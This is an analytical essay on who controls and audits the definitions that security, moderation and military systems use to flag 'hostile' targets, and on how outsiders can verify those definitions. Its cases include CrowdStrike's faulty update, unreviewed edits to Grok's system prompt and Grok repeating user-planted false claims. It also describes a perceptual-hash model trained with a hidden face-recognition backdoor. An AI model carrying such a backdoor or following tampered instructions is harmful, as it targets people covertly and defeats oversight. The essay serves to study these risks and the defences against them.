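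CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a template the company added in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every update put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never needed the missing value.

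On July 19, a CrowdStrike update put a specific condition in field 21. The validator passed the update because it was written as if the code would supply 21 values, but the code supplied fewer. On customers' computers, the software tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automated tests didn't catch the problem because all 12 of their fixed cases had a wildcard in that field. A set of protected cases in which no agent makes more than 50 requests a day has the same weakness.

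Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and customers at first had to fix them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024).

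The failure was accidental, and it crashed computers rather than blocking the wrong target. The faulty content was also a set of behavioral rules, separate from Falcon's AI models. But the failure shows that an edit to a definition can reach millions of computers in little more than an hour without anyone at the affected organizations approving it. An entry that blocked a lawful program could have spread the same way, and would have been harder to notice than the crashes.

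CrowdStrike now tests each new piece of detection content, tries specific values in every field, and releases updates to successively larger groups while watching for crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in false alarms. It also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. "The configuration now is being treated as code," Meyers told Congress, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Customers can delay or refuse the updates, and CrowdStrike can't override their choice.

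Most of these measures detect malfunctions. A sudden increase in false alarms would expose a definition that flagged thousands of ordinary programs, but not one that flagged a single competitor's product. Customer control is more useful against redirection, because the developer can no longer unilaterally change the definition in force. Customers need to know what an update does to use that control well. CrowdStrike promised release notes, but a customer who refuses an update because of something in the notes also misses the latest information about real threats.

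Swalwell (2024), the senior Democrat at the hearing, recalled that a faulty update from the security company Symantec caused similar crashes in 2007, and that Symantec then changed how it released updates. Despite this warning to the industry, CrowdStrike was using the lighter process 17 years later.

### The edits to Grok's prompt

Unlike the staff at CrowdStrike, who followed a procedure that failed to catch the fault, employees at xAI changed the chatbot Grok's system prompt without following one. Grok isn't a defensive system, but it reads its system prompt at run time, just as a policy-conditioned classifier reads its policy, and an unreviewed edit can take effect just as quickly.

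In February 2025, users discovered that somebody had edited Grok's system prompt to make it ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the edit once people pointed it out. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin said the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The public caught the edit because users could read the prompt.

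At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, somebody changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI required review of prompt changes, but its systems let somebody put one into effect without that review.

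According to IT-Online, the company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, on July 7, the same problem arose in a different way when an update to other code brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours. xAI did not call it unauthorized, so the promise that nobody could edit a prompt without review may have held. But a review that covers only changes to the prompt file would miss instructions added through code. xAI said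 it noticed the bad responses on the morning of July 8 and immediately began investigating, so somebody was monitoring Grok's output, but the bot kept posting for hours.

xAI only partly kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts. Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from the published history. He blamed xAI's practice of copying prompts to GitHub by hand and suggested publishing them automatically whenever they went live. Willison (2025) noted that same month that xAI did post later corrections. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts, but found no such transparency for the leading models of Google DeepMind or Meta.

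xAI then seems to have stopped publishing the prompts. In September 2026, its GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed updates to other projects that month, but the collection of prompts had last changed on November 18, 2025. Since xAI had revised Grok's prompts repeatedly in 2025, it seems more likely that the public copy is out of date than that the prompts stayed the same for almost ten months.

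Outsiders have little evidence about the other two promises. IBTimes UK's August 2026 account of Grok's failures, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, mentions no unauthorized edit after May 2025. That is mildly encouraging, but the article couldn't include an edit that nobody noticed. Users caused the failure that prompted the article by putting false claims about Musk in their profiles and asking Grok to repeat them. Change control over the prompt doesn't prevent this kind of failure, because the text comes from outside the prompt.

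### How much extra approvers help

If each of n approvers independently lets an abusive edit through with probability p, the edit gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. With three approvers and p = 10%, that is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

The approvers at one company usually share a boss. Let q be the probability that a common superior pressures all of them and they all give in. The edit now passes with probability

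q + (1 − q)pⁿ

If q is 5%, three approvers let through 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%. That is roughly 50 times the 0.1% that independent approvers would let through.

| Number of approvers | All independent | Common superior can pressure them 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Adding a second approver helps a great deal even when all the approvers share a superior, but adding a fourth and fifth helps almost not at all. Reducing the pressure from the superior does more. If q falls to 2.5%, three approvers let through about 2.6% of bad edits. Now suppose q is still 5% but the superior has no power over one of the three, perhaps because that person belongs to an outside body. A bad edit then gets through under pressure only if that person also makes a mistake, and the share let through is 0.05 × 0.1 +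 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.6%.

Approvers can also fail together without anyone pressuring them. All three may read the same misleading reason, or trust the same incomplete list of newly flagged agents. Three AI reviewers that run on the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so an operator shouldn't count them as three independent approvers.

An editor who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 2% with independent approvers and about 65% with the common superior, assuming that each attempt gives the superior a fresh 5% chance. Approvers should therefore see every earlier rejection, including rejections of similar edits worded differently.

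The percentages are illustrative. Real values of p and q would be hard to measure because abusive edits that succeed often stay hidden. More approvers also block more good edits. If each one wrongly rejects 5% of sound security updates, 14% of them will meet at least one objection from a panel of three. During an attack, the resulting delay could be more dangerous than the risk of abuse.

### Edits that cannot wait

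Attackers can change their methods faster than a committee can meet. The intrusion at Hugging Face took a weekend, so a panel that met on Monday would have been too late to approve a new rule against it. Meyers told Congress that threats sometimes change "minute-by-minute" and that CrowdStrike was releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day.

The objection is strongest for details that attackers can change at will, such as addresses, file names and stolen tokens, and much weaker for the meaning of "hostile". The marketplace may need to block a stolen token within minutes, but no attack requires it to add "or collect data at scale without consent" to its definition within days. Some cases fall in between, because a new method of attack may need a new rule. CrowdStrike's faulty update was about new methods, but its purpose was to gather data on possible threats, so running it first on the company's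 own machines for a few hours would probably have done little harm. By September 2024, the company had staged releases in place, and Meyers gave no sign that it would send updates less often.

Narrow pre-approved edits work well for details that change quickly. Reviewers approve a form once, and staff can then fill in its blanks without further approval. For the credential agent, a form might allow staff to revoke a token if the log shows it using credentials issued to a different account. Staff could revoke a stolen token at once, but the sales manager couldn't add her clause, because the form has no place for it. She could still enter the price bot's token with false evidence, so the software itself should check the log entry.

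CrowdStrike's templates worked in much this way, and their failure shows the danger of approving a form and then trusting everything that fits it. The company stress-tested the template in March 2024 and released several updates without trouble. The July update that failed was the first to use field 21 for anything specific. A pre-approved edit can skip the meeting, but it still needs automated tests and, where possible, a short staged release.

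When no form fits, an engineer on duty may have to write a new rule and put it into force alone. An expiry date limits the damage. For example, the rule might lapse after 72 hours unless it has gone through the full procedure. NIST has long kept such emergency changes within change control, and an older version of its text, in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, explicitly includes them. Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, a local rule based on the same control, tells the people responsible for its systems to plan how they will identify and deploy emergency changes.

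An abusive editor could declare one emergency after another. Ten 72-hour edits a year add up to 30 days, so the operator should require full review before renewing an expired rule or accepting a reworded copy. Expiry also does little if the editor needs only three days, as they might to block an opposition party's accounts until the polls close.

Emergency edits should therefore trigger only actions that the operator can undo. The credential agent could suspend a token for 72 hours and then restore it. But if a hunter-killer AI wiped the wrong computers, it could not restore their data, even if the emergency rule had an expiry date. The operator of such an AI should write and test its definitions before an emergency and accept that the AI will sometimes miss new threats.

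Reviewers can check every fast edit after its release, not just a sample. At CrowdStrike's rate of about 4,000 edits a year, spending an hour on each would occupy about two full-time employees, which a company of that size can easily afford. The reviewers could look at whom each edit actually flagged, evidence that nobody has before a release.

Reviewing a change after it takes effect can't prevent the first abuse, but it can discourage another if editors expect consequences. When xAI explained the May 2025 edit to Grok, it didn't say what had happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

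## How outsiders can check what the definition contains

Change control happens inside the organization that runs the system, so outsiders usually have to take its word that anyone followed the procedure. Users caught the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt because they could read it. Publishing a defensive system's definition of hostile behavior is riskier, because attackers can read it too. The messaging app Signal publishes most of its code but keeps its spam filter secret. Its developers explained that spammers would read the code and "adjust their tactics to gain an advantage" (quoted in Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023, *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, a paper from Google).

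Publishing a definition helps attackers more when they can easily change what it describes. If the marketplace publishes its rule against agents that "seek credentials they were not issued", a password thief learns little, because nobody can steal passwords without doing that. If it publishes a limit of 1,000 pages an hour, an attacker can stay under the limit by reading 999. A published list of malicious files helps even more, because attackers can check their files against it and alter any that match.

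Some lists also have to stay private because an entry may contain personal information or name a legitimate website that criminals have taken over.

Publishing only the fingerprints wouldn't tell the public much. *client csam scanning a disaster already*, a blog post by giovanh (2021), explains that only somebody who already has an image can match it to its fingerprint. This is true of ordinary cryptographic fingerprints, but systems that look for images often use perceptual fingerprints, which stay similar when somebody resizes or slightly edits a picture. Thomas and colleagues cite research showing that people can sometimes work backward from a perceptual fingerprint to the image.

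If the list stays hidden, the operator can change it without outsiders noticing, a risk Kulshrestha and Mayer warned about in their own prototype. Cryptographers have since looked for ways to let outsiders check facts about a list without reading it.

### Apple's two-jurisdiction rule

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare photos stored in iCloud with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. According to Bellare's *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System*, the system would detect and report a user once the number of matching photos passed a threshold. Other photos would remain hidden from the system, and users would not learn what was on the list. Apple published the matching method in *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021), partly to inform the public about how it worked.

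Knowing the method doesn't reveal the list. Apple's answer was to use only entries that child safety organizations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied. If L₁ and L₂ are the lists from two such organizations, the list in force is

L = L₁ ∩ L₂

A government that controlled one organization could not add a dissident's leaflet to L by itself, but it could remove an entry, because anything missing from L₁ is also missing from L. More generally, if an entry needs the support of k out of n curators, adding a bad entry takes k corrupt curators and keeping a good one off takes n − k + 1. Requiring both organizations to agree is sensible when a false accusation is worse than a missed image, though the system also misses any image that only one country's organization knows about.

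Two governments that share intelligence could still cooperate, each pressing the organization in its own country to list a leaflet that both want to find. Requiring organizations in more countries to list an item would make this harder, but would also shrink the list.

Another weakness was that Apple's cryptography didn't enforce the two-jurisdiction rule, so the rule was only a promise about how Apple would fill the list. Bartusek, Garg and colleagues point out in *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content* that whoever set up the system was "completely free to choose the set" of entries, as long as it stayed below a public size limit. They also found that Apple's proof of security held only when the limit was large, which meant a dishonest operator could include many more entries than an honest one would use.

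Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after security researchers and civil liberties groups protested, and abandoned it in December 2022. No one knows whether the rule would have withstood government pressure.

### Certification, proof of absence and notice

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, propose three protocols that can be added to systems like Apple's. The protocols let the public verify that outside groups approved the list, prove that a particular lawful item isn't on it, and eventually notify users whose content the system wrongly matched. Scheffler and colleagues describe them as practical and efficient, but say technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that applies it.

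In certification, an outside group inspects the list and approves it with a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The operator must then prove that its hidden list is the one the group approved. The accompanying code, citp's *public-verification* (2021), combines zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement true without revealing anything else, with a type of signature that can merge many approvals into one.

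Bartusek and colleagues built a related guarantee into a messaging system and measured its cost. In their design, the operator can identify the original sender of a reported message only if the content is on its list L. Suppose that n authorities have approved the lists A₁ to Aₙ. Users' software can check that

L ⊆ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

without learning what any of the lists contain. To get an unapproved entry past this check, an attacker would have to corrupt the operator and every authority while they were setting up the system. Signing a message or checking a signature takes tens of milliseconds. The signature is about 3.5 kilobytes, which adds less than 1% to a typical 400-kilobyte image, and the extra computation adds about 15% to delivery time.

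A certificate depends on the groups that sign it, and they may miss a bad entry among thousands or sign because their government told them to. Their approval of the original list also doesn't address the danger of later additions. *Mild Asymmetric Message Franking*, by Huang, Lai and colleagues, gives control of the list to a "legislative agency" and enforcement to a separate moderator. When the agency lists something new, it issues a token that lets the moderator go back through messages that recipients have already reported. The moderator can't identify the sender of an unlisted message without the agency's help, and the agency can't tell whether somebody sent a given message. But if the agency adds last year's protest leaflet, the moderator can identify people who sent it before it was banned.

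Proof of absence puts less trust in the certifiers. Suppose that a newspaper wants to know that a list doesn't contain its front page. One way to build such a proof starts with an operator that hides every fingerprint h by raising it to a secret power B, so that devices hold only values of the form h^B:

1. The operator publishes g^B, where g is a number everyone knows. This commits it to B without revealing B.
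2. The newspaper sends the fingerprint h of its front page.
3. The operator returns h^B, with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same B as in g^B.
4. Anyone can now search the hidden list for h^B and see that it is missing.

The newspaper learns nothing about the other entries. But if the operator answered everybody, a criminal could ask about his own files and discover which ones were safe to send, so the operator would have to restrict the service to vetted organizations or content. The proof also covers only what people think to ask about, and the newspaper has to ask again whenever the list changes. The proof resembles a protected case in the operator's own tests, except that an outsider can verify the result.

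Notifying people who were matched by mistake can reach victims whom nobody thought to ask about. But it may not help a dissident whose leaflet an official deliberately listed, because the operator would consider that match correct. The operator could instead notify everyone it matched, but that would also warn the criminals it was looking for. A long enough delay might reduce the damage to investigations.

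There is little sign that anyone has deployed these protocols. Scheffler and colleagues wrote their code for Apple's system, which Apple abandoned, and as of January 2025 nobody had changed the code since December 2022.

### One signed list for everyone

Thomas and colleagues start from the assumption that operators and curators may cheat if they think they can avoid being caught. They compared eight earlier proposals for private matching and concluded that none could prove who had listed an item, that every user faced the same list, or that an auditor could reconstruct the list. Their own design works like this:

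1. Each curator computes the fingerprint h of a harmful file, signs it and sends the fingerprint and signature to the operator. The curator keeps the file itself and shows it only to approved auditors.
2. The operator chooses which entries to enforce, perhaps only those that several curators have signed. It hides each fingerprint using a secret number B, and encrypts the signatures so that only somebody who has the matching file can read them.
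3. The operator computes a single fingerprint of the whole hidden list and adds it to a public log. It then sends the list to users' devices, which check that their copy matches the newest entry in the log.
4. To check a file, a device picks a random number A and sends h^A. The operator returns (h^A)^B, and the device removes A to obtain h^B, which it looks up in its copy of the list.
5. If the device finds a match, it decrypts the curators' signatures and verifies them. If any signature fails, it treats the file as harmless. Otherwise it blocks the file or warns the user.

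The fourth step works because

((h^A)^B)^(1/A) = h^B

The operator sees only h^A, which looks random, so it doesn't learn which file the user has. Nor does it learn the verdict.

The log is a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one "root" remains. Changing any earlier version of the list would change the root. An operator can prove that a version is in the log by supplying one fingerprint per level of the tree, or ten for a log of 1,024 versions. Devices compare the root with a copy on a public bulletin board or with copies held by outside witnesses. If the operator sends journalists a special list, their devices will either reject it or reveal an extra version in the log.

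Anyone can audit the log without special permission. They can ask for proof that the operator has only ever added to it, and check the timestamps to see whether the operator keeps switching between lists. Users can also give a court or a reporter the blocked file and the curators' signatures, which prove who listed it. A privileged auditor, who can see the underlying files, can also recompute every entry and judge whether each file is really harmful. Thomas and colleagues don't say who should have this access, although the choice matters a great deal when the suspected abuser is the government.

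They also tested a second version for devices that can't store the whole list. The server keeps the list, and the device requests one section of it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, prevents the server from learning which section. The figures below are for a Pixel 6 Pro phone and one curator, and exclude network delay.

| | List on the device | List on the server |
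|---|---|---|
| Permanent storage on the phone | about 98 MB for a million entries | none |
| Phone's computing time per check | about 0.17 ms | about 5.7 ms |
| Data sent and received per check | 32 bytes each way | about 93 KB sent, 10 KB received |
| Server's computing time per check | about 0.08 ms | 183 ms for 54,613 entries, 1.4 seconds for 873,813 |

The first version is efficient enough for a messaging app. Each additional signature adds 64 bytes to an entry, so requiring signatures from three curators would bring a million-entry list to about 226 MB. The second version is too slow for instant checks, and an attacker could overload the server with requests that take far more computation to answer than to make.

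Both versions use SHA-256, a standard cryptographic fingerprint. Nobody knows how to create two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so it would defeat the trick in the Kaspersky allegations, in which a saboteur made a junk file with the same signature as a legitimate one. But changing a single pixel in a listed image also changes its fingerprint completely, so the design misses nearly everything except exact copies.

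It also depends on people complaining. Thomas and colleagues assume that wronged users will complain and that their complaints will lead to corrections, and they acknowledge a serious risk of censorship if either assumption fails. A dissident may be unwilling to complain because doing so reveals that they had the file. They can report it through an anonymity network such as Tor, or leave the work to a privileged auditor.

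The marketplace couldn't adopt all of this design, because it has to know the verdict before it can revoke a token. It could still have curators sign their entries, keep a public log of every version of its list, and give the owner of any blocked agent the signed entry. If a curator that also worked for the price bot's competitors had signed the entry, the bot's owner could show the signature to a judge as evidence.

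### A second purpose in the matching model

Proofs about a list assume that a match means what people think it means. With perceptual fingerprints this isn't guaranteed, because a trained model may compute them. Let φ(x) be the fingerprint that the model gives image x. The system reports a match when φ(x) is close enough to φ(e) for some entry e in the list:

T = { x : distance(φ(x), φ(e)) ≤ r for some e in L }

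An editor can therefore change the targets by changing φ while barely changing L. Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London demonstrated this in 2023. They trained a model to recognize edited copies of known images and, secretly, the face of one chosen person. It identified that person 67% of the time and was no worse at detecting copies. Adding a single image to the list was enough to activate the hidden face recognition, and that image could look like the illegal material the list was supposed to contain.

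Certification would probably not expose this arrangement. A reviewer who inspected the new image would see that it belonged on the list and approve it. A log would correctly show that everyone had the same list. A proof of absence might fail if somebody asked about a photo of the targeted person, but it would pass for a newspaper's front page, and the person may not know they are a target.

The SHA-256 fingerprints in Thomas and colleagues' design prevent this attack because SHA-256 is not trained and its workings are public. An operator that wants to catch edited images has to use a matching method that is harder to inspect. Publishing the model's weights would let researchers test it, but they would still have to guess whose face to try.

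### Why the proofs stop at lists

A list of exact file fingerprints fully determines what the system will catch, because the system won't flag a file whose fingerprint isn't on the list. If the definition is a trained classifier or policy text, outsiders can verify its exact contents and still not know whom it covers.

Some of the guarantees carry over. The marketplace could publish a single fingerprint of its model, policy text, threshold and settings in a public log every day. Agents' owners could then confirm that the marketplace had not changed any of these, or tried a different policy on some agents, without logging another version. Zero-knowledge techniques can also prove that a model with a particular fingerprint gave a particular verdict on a particular record, although larger models require more computation.

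Certification and proofs that the definition leaves something out lose most of their value. A civil liberties group could sign the marketplace's clause about collecting data without realizing that the model would apply it to a research tool. A proof that the model cleared one of that tool's records, with 400 page requests, doesn't cover tomorrow's record with 450. To promise that "the system never flags research in the public interest", the operator would have to prove that the model would clear every record such a tool could produce. Nobody has a precise test for identifying those records, and if somebody did, the operator could use it as the definition.

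The operator also controls the record given to the model. If the operator leaves out the fact that an agent had permission, the proof will correctly show that the model flagged the record it was given. So to find out whom a classifier or policy text would flag, an outsider has to test it on cases or study whom it has already flagged.

### Paired test cases

An auditor can write two cases that are identical except for their political content and see whether the system treats them differently. For the marketplace, the auditor might describe a research tool that reads 3,000 advertisements a day and logs in with its own credentials. In one version the tool collects the governing party's advertisements, and in the other it collects the opposition's.

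Suppose that the auditor writes 200 such pairs and the system gives the same verdict on both halves of 180. In the remaining 20 pairs it flags only the opposition version 17 times and only the governing party's version three times. If politics made no difference, each of these 20 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

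2 × (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0026

or about 0.26%. Random variation between runs of a model is therefore an unlikely explanation. The auditor should still check the 20 pairs by hand, in case the political wording accidentally changed something else, such as how aggressive the tool sounds.

The method works without access to the policy or the weights, so the operator can keep both secret. But the operator must accept test cases and return verdicts, and an attacker with the same access could try out different disguises. Limiting access to approved auditors reduces that danger but lets the operator or a government influence who the auditors are. The operator might also recognize test cases and judge them more leniently. An auditor can make them harder to recognize by mixing them with ordinary traffic.

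Paired tests miss definitions that flag ordinary habits common in a political group. XKeyscore's rule about Tor bridges contained no political terms, so two users with opposite politics would have received the same label. The Xinjiang platform's clause about avoiding the front door would also pass a paired test. To catch such definitions, an auditor has to vary the habit instead of the politics, then check which groups tend to have that habit.

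A test that changed only the political party would also miss the seven-word clause at the marketplace, because the system would flag both versions of the research tool. To expose the exemption for the operator's own analytics agent, the auditor would have to change the tool's owner instead.

### Statistics on who gets flagged

Operators could publish how many people or agents they flag in each group. These counts reveal effects that nobody thought to test for, including those that arise because the definition flags habits common in a group. They can also miss a small group completely if the categories are too broad.

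Suppose a system normally flags about 1,000 people out of a million each month, and an editor adds 50 activists. If flags occur independently, the monthly count typically varies by about √1,000, or 32, so a rise to 1,050 would not look unusual. But if the 50 activists belong to an organization with 500 members, the system has flagged at least 10% of that organization, compared with about 0.1% of the population, and the difference is obvious.

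Calculating the second figure requires a list of the organization's members. An operator that kept such a list would have the ideal starting point for redirection. The organization can more safely ask its own members whether the system has blocked them and compare the result with the published average. Members who have had trouble are more likely to answer, which would exaggerate the rate, but if most members reply, this bias can't raise a true rate of 0.1% to 10%.

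An investigator can use the figures to decide whose cases to examine, but a high rate doesn't establish that anyone wanted to target the group. A group of security researchers, for example, may set off alarms because its members handle malicious software all day.

### What random probes can miss

An auditor with no idea who the victims might be can test people at random. Suppose the auditor submits n randomly chosen records and the system flags none of them. If the true share of the population that it flags is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the auditor can't rule out with 95% confidence:

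r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 probes the limit is about 1%. That sounds reassuring, but 1% of a million people is 10,000.

If the editor has targeted 50 people in that million, the probability that 300 random probes include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 50/1,000,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.015

or 1.5%. The audit would miss all 50 more than 98 times out of 100, even if the system flagged every one of them without fail.

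| Random probes, none flagged | Highest flag rate not ruled out | The same rate in people per million | Chance of including any of the 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 78% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 50 | 95% |

Sixty thousand probes is feasible if software can submit the records and the operator cooperates, but not if an auditor has to investigate each person by hand. The random sample works well for detecting a broad change, such as a lowered threshold that flags 2% of everyone, but it is nearly useless for detecting a short list of enemies.

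The auditor is much more likely to find a target by guessing which groups the targets belong to. Suppose that 30 of the 50 targets are among 2,000 journalists and campaigners. If the auditor draws the 300 probes from this group, the chance of including at least one target rises to about 99%. The journalists and campaigners would have to agree to let the auditor test their records, and the other 20 targets might belong to a group the auditor never considered.

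Telling people when the system has acted against them avoids the guesswork, because the notice goes directly to the victims. If each of the 50 has a 5% chance of complaining to somebody who will investigate, the probability of at least one complaint is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This estimate assumes that they decide independently, but a government that frightens one of them into silence will probably frighten the others. It also assumes that they find out. A token's owner will notice if the marketplace revokes it, but XKeyscore could mark a reader of *Linux Journal* without the reader noticing.

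## Courts, commissions and commanders as authorities over the definition

Outsiders who discover that a definition covers the wrong people still need someone with the authority to change it. When a government operates the system, the body with that authority is often part of the same government, so its independence matters as much as its formal powers. US military rules on the use of force, German approval of intelligence search terms and a new Japanese commission on cyberattacks handle this differently, and can be compared by asking who writes the definition, who must approve it, who sees individual uses, and who can remove the overseer.

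### The US rules on hostile forces

The US military has had standing written rules on hostility since 1994. Its Standing Rules of Engagement govern operations outside US territory and the air and sea defense of the country. The current version dates from 2005, and *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still described it as the baseline in March 2026. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy with many classified passages removed, and it contains three definitions of hostility.

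Two of the three definitions concern conduct. A "hostile act" is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. "Hostile intent" is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Both also cover force that would impede a US military mission. The third definition, "declared hostile force", covers any civilian, paramilitary or military force, or any terrorists, that the "appropriate US authority" has declared hostile. Troops can attack such a force without waiting for it to do anything.

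The Army lawyers' *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) describes this as a shift from conduct to status. If H is the set of people who belong to declared hostile forces, the set of targets is

T = { x : x commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent } ∪ H

A soldier judges the first part on the spot, but someone far away decides the second. Adding a group to H makes all its members targets, including those who have never used or threatened force. The soldier then only has to confirm that a person is a member and is not surrendering or incapacitated by wounds or illness.

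The public doesn't know who can add a group to H. The handbook calls the authority "limited" and refers readers to a paragraph in an appendix, but the Pentagon withheld that paragraph from the released copy.

The conduct definitions leave a lot to judgment. "Imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate, and according to the section on naval operations, no list of actions can define hostile intent in every case. Under the handbook, people at any level can decide whether force is imminent. A ship's captain with seconds to respond to a missile needs that freedom, but the same text would give little guidance to an AI system applying it or to a person checking the system's verdicts.

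The secretary of defense approves the standing rules of engagement, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them, and commanders adapt them to each mission. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* explains that lawyers, planners and other specialists draft the detailed versions, which can pass through as many as nine levels of command. Commanders at every level can make the approved rules stricter if they notify the secretary, but certain permissions need the secretary's approval. A private operator could similarly let staff narrow a definition freely but require approval to widen it. It would still have to watch for abusive exemptions, such as one that protects a partner's password-stealing agent.

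All the overseers in this arrangement work for the people they oversee. The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* reports that military lawyers review deliberate airstrikes by US Africa Command and decide whether the intended targets are legal combatants. It also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired three military lawyers in February 2025, calling them "roadblocks" to the president's orders. Hegseth considers the rules of engagement overbearing and wants to give troops more authority. Human Rights Watch says in *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) that his department has deliberately weakened the positions and procedures meant to ensure compliance with the laws of war.

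As these checks weakened, the lists became more important. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* describes new rules that let senior officers strike without White House approval if the target already has an official terrorist designation. Later in 2025, the military began attacking boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. After three strikes, the administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Pentagon officials who briefed lawmakers couldn't provide a list of the designated organizations, according to PBS's *Trump declares U.S. in non-international armed conflict with drug cartels*. The Intercept's *Trump Has a Secret List of 24 “Designated Terrorist Organizations”* (2025) later put the number at 24 and named some of them.

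The administration says it is acting in self-defense. *Killing Spree*, a report by the Latin America human rights group WOLA, calls the strikes extrajudicial executions and says the Justice Department's legal memo on them remains secret. Designating a group as terrorist isn't necessarily the same as declaring it hostile under the Standing Rules, and outsiders can't tell how the two relate because so much of both is secret. Secrecy also keeps lawmakers from objecting to particular names on a list they haven't seen.

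The secretary can also broaden a definition openly. Commanders of U.S. military bases could once act against a drone only inside the fence line. According to Breaking Defense (2026), guidance that Hegseth signed in December 2025 lets them act farther out and treats unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility as a threat. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said in a statement quoted by Stars and Stripes (2026) that unauthorized drone flights are a surveillance threat "even before they breach an installation perimeter". The wording is reasonable for a foreign agent filming aircraft from across the road, but depending on how commanders apply it, it could also cover a journalist filming a detention center on a base.

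Requiring a person to confirm each attack wouldn't solve this problem. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, argues that policymakers who focus on keeping a "human in the loop" overlook the people who shape a system earlier. He wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control at several stages, including target development. For a trigger definition, that would mean control over the wording and the list as well as the final decision to fire.

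### Search terms from the NSA

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, took some of its definitions from another country. For years it searched intercepted communications for phone numbers, email addresses and other terms supplied by the NSA. In 2015 Germans learned that some of these terms concerned European officials and companies, and that the BND had rejected about 40,000 of them. A committee of the parliament, which is responsible for overseeing the BND, asked to see the rejected terms. The government instead appointed a former federal judge, Kurt Graulich, to examine them, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court allowed the government to withhold the list from the committee.

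A second case succeeded without anyone having to publish the list of search terms. A group of mostly journalists who covered human rights abuses challenged a 2016 law that gave the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad a statutory basis. The court explained in its summary, *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service's powers to conduct surveillance* (2020), that German authorities must respect fundamental rights even when they monitor foreigners in other countries. Its ruling therefore applied to the rules for choosing search terms rather than to particular terms.

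The court held that surveillance needs sufficiently specific purposes, that the choice of search terms must be proportionate, and that the law must prohibit discrimination and protect confidential communications with journalists and lawyers. It also required continual, independent legal oversight with full access to the surveillance process. According to a summary by the German parliament, the court found the same defects when the BND used search terms from foreign services as when it used its own. An operator is therefore still responsible when it uses someone else's definition.

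The court gave parliament until the end of 2021 to fix the law. Parliament then created the Independent Control Council, a body of senior lawyers with court-like powers. taz's *Geheimdienstkontrolle aus einer Hand* reports that the BND needs the council's approval to filter communications by particular numbers or search terms. Its members can enter the intelligence agencies' offices, use their computers and demand documents and answers.

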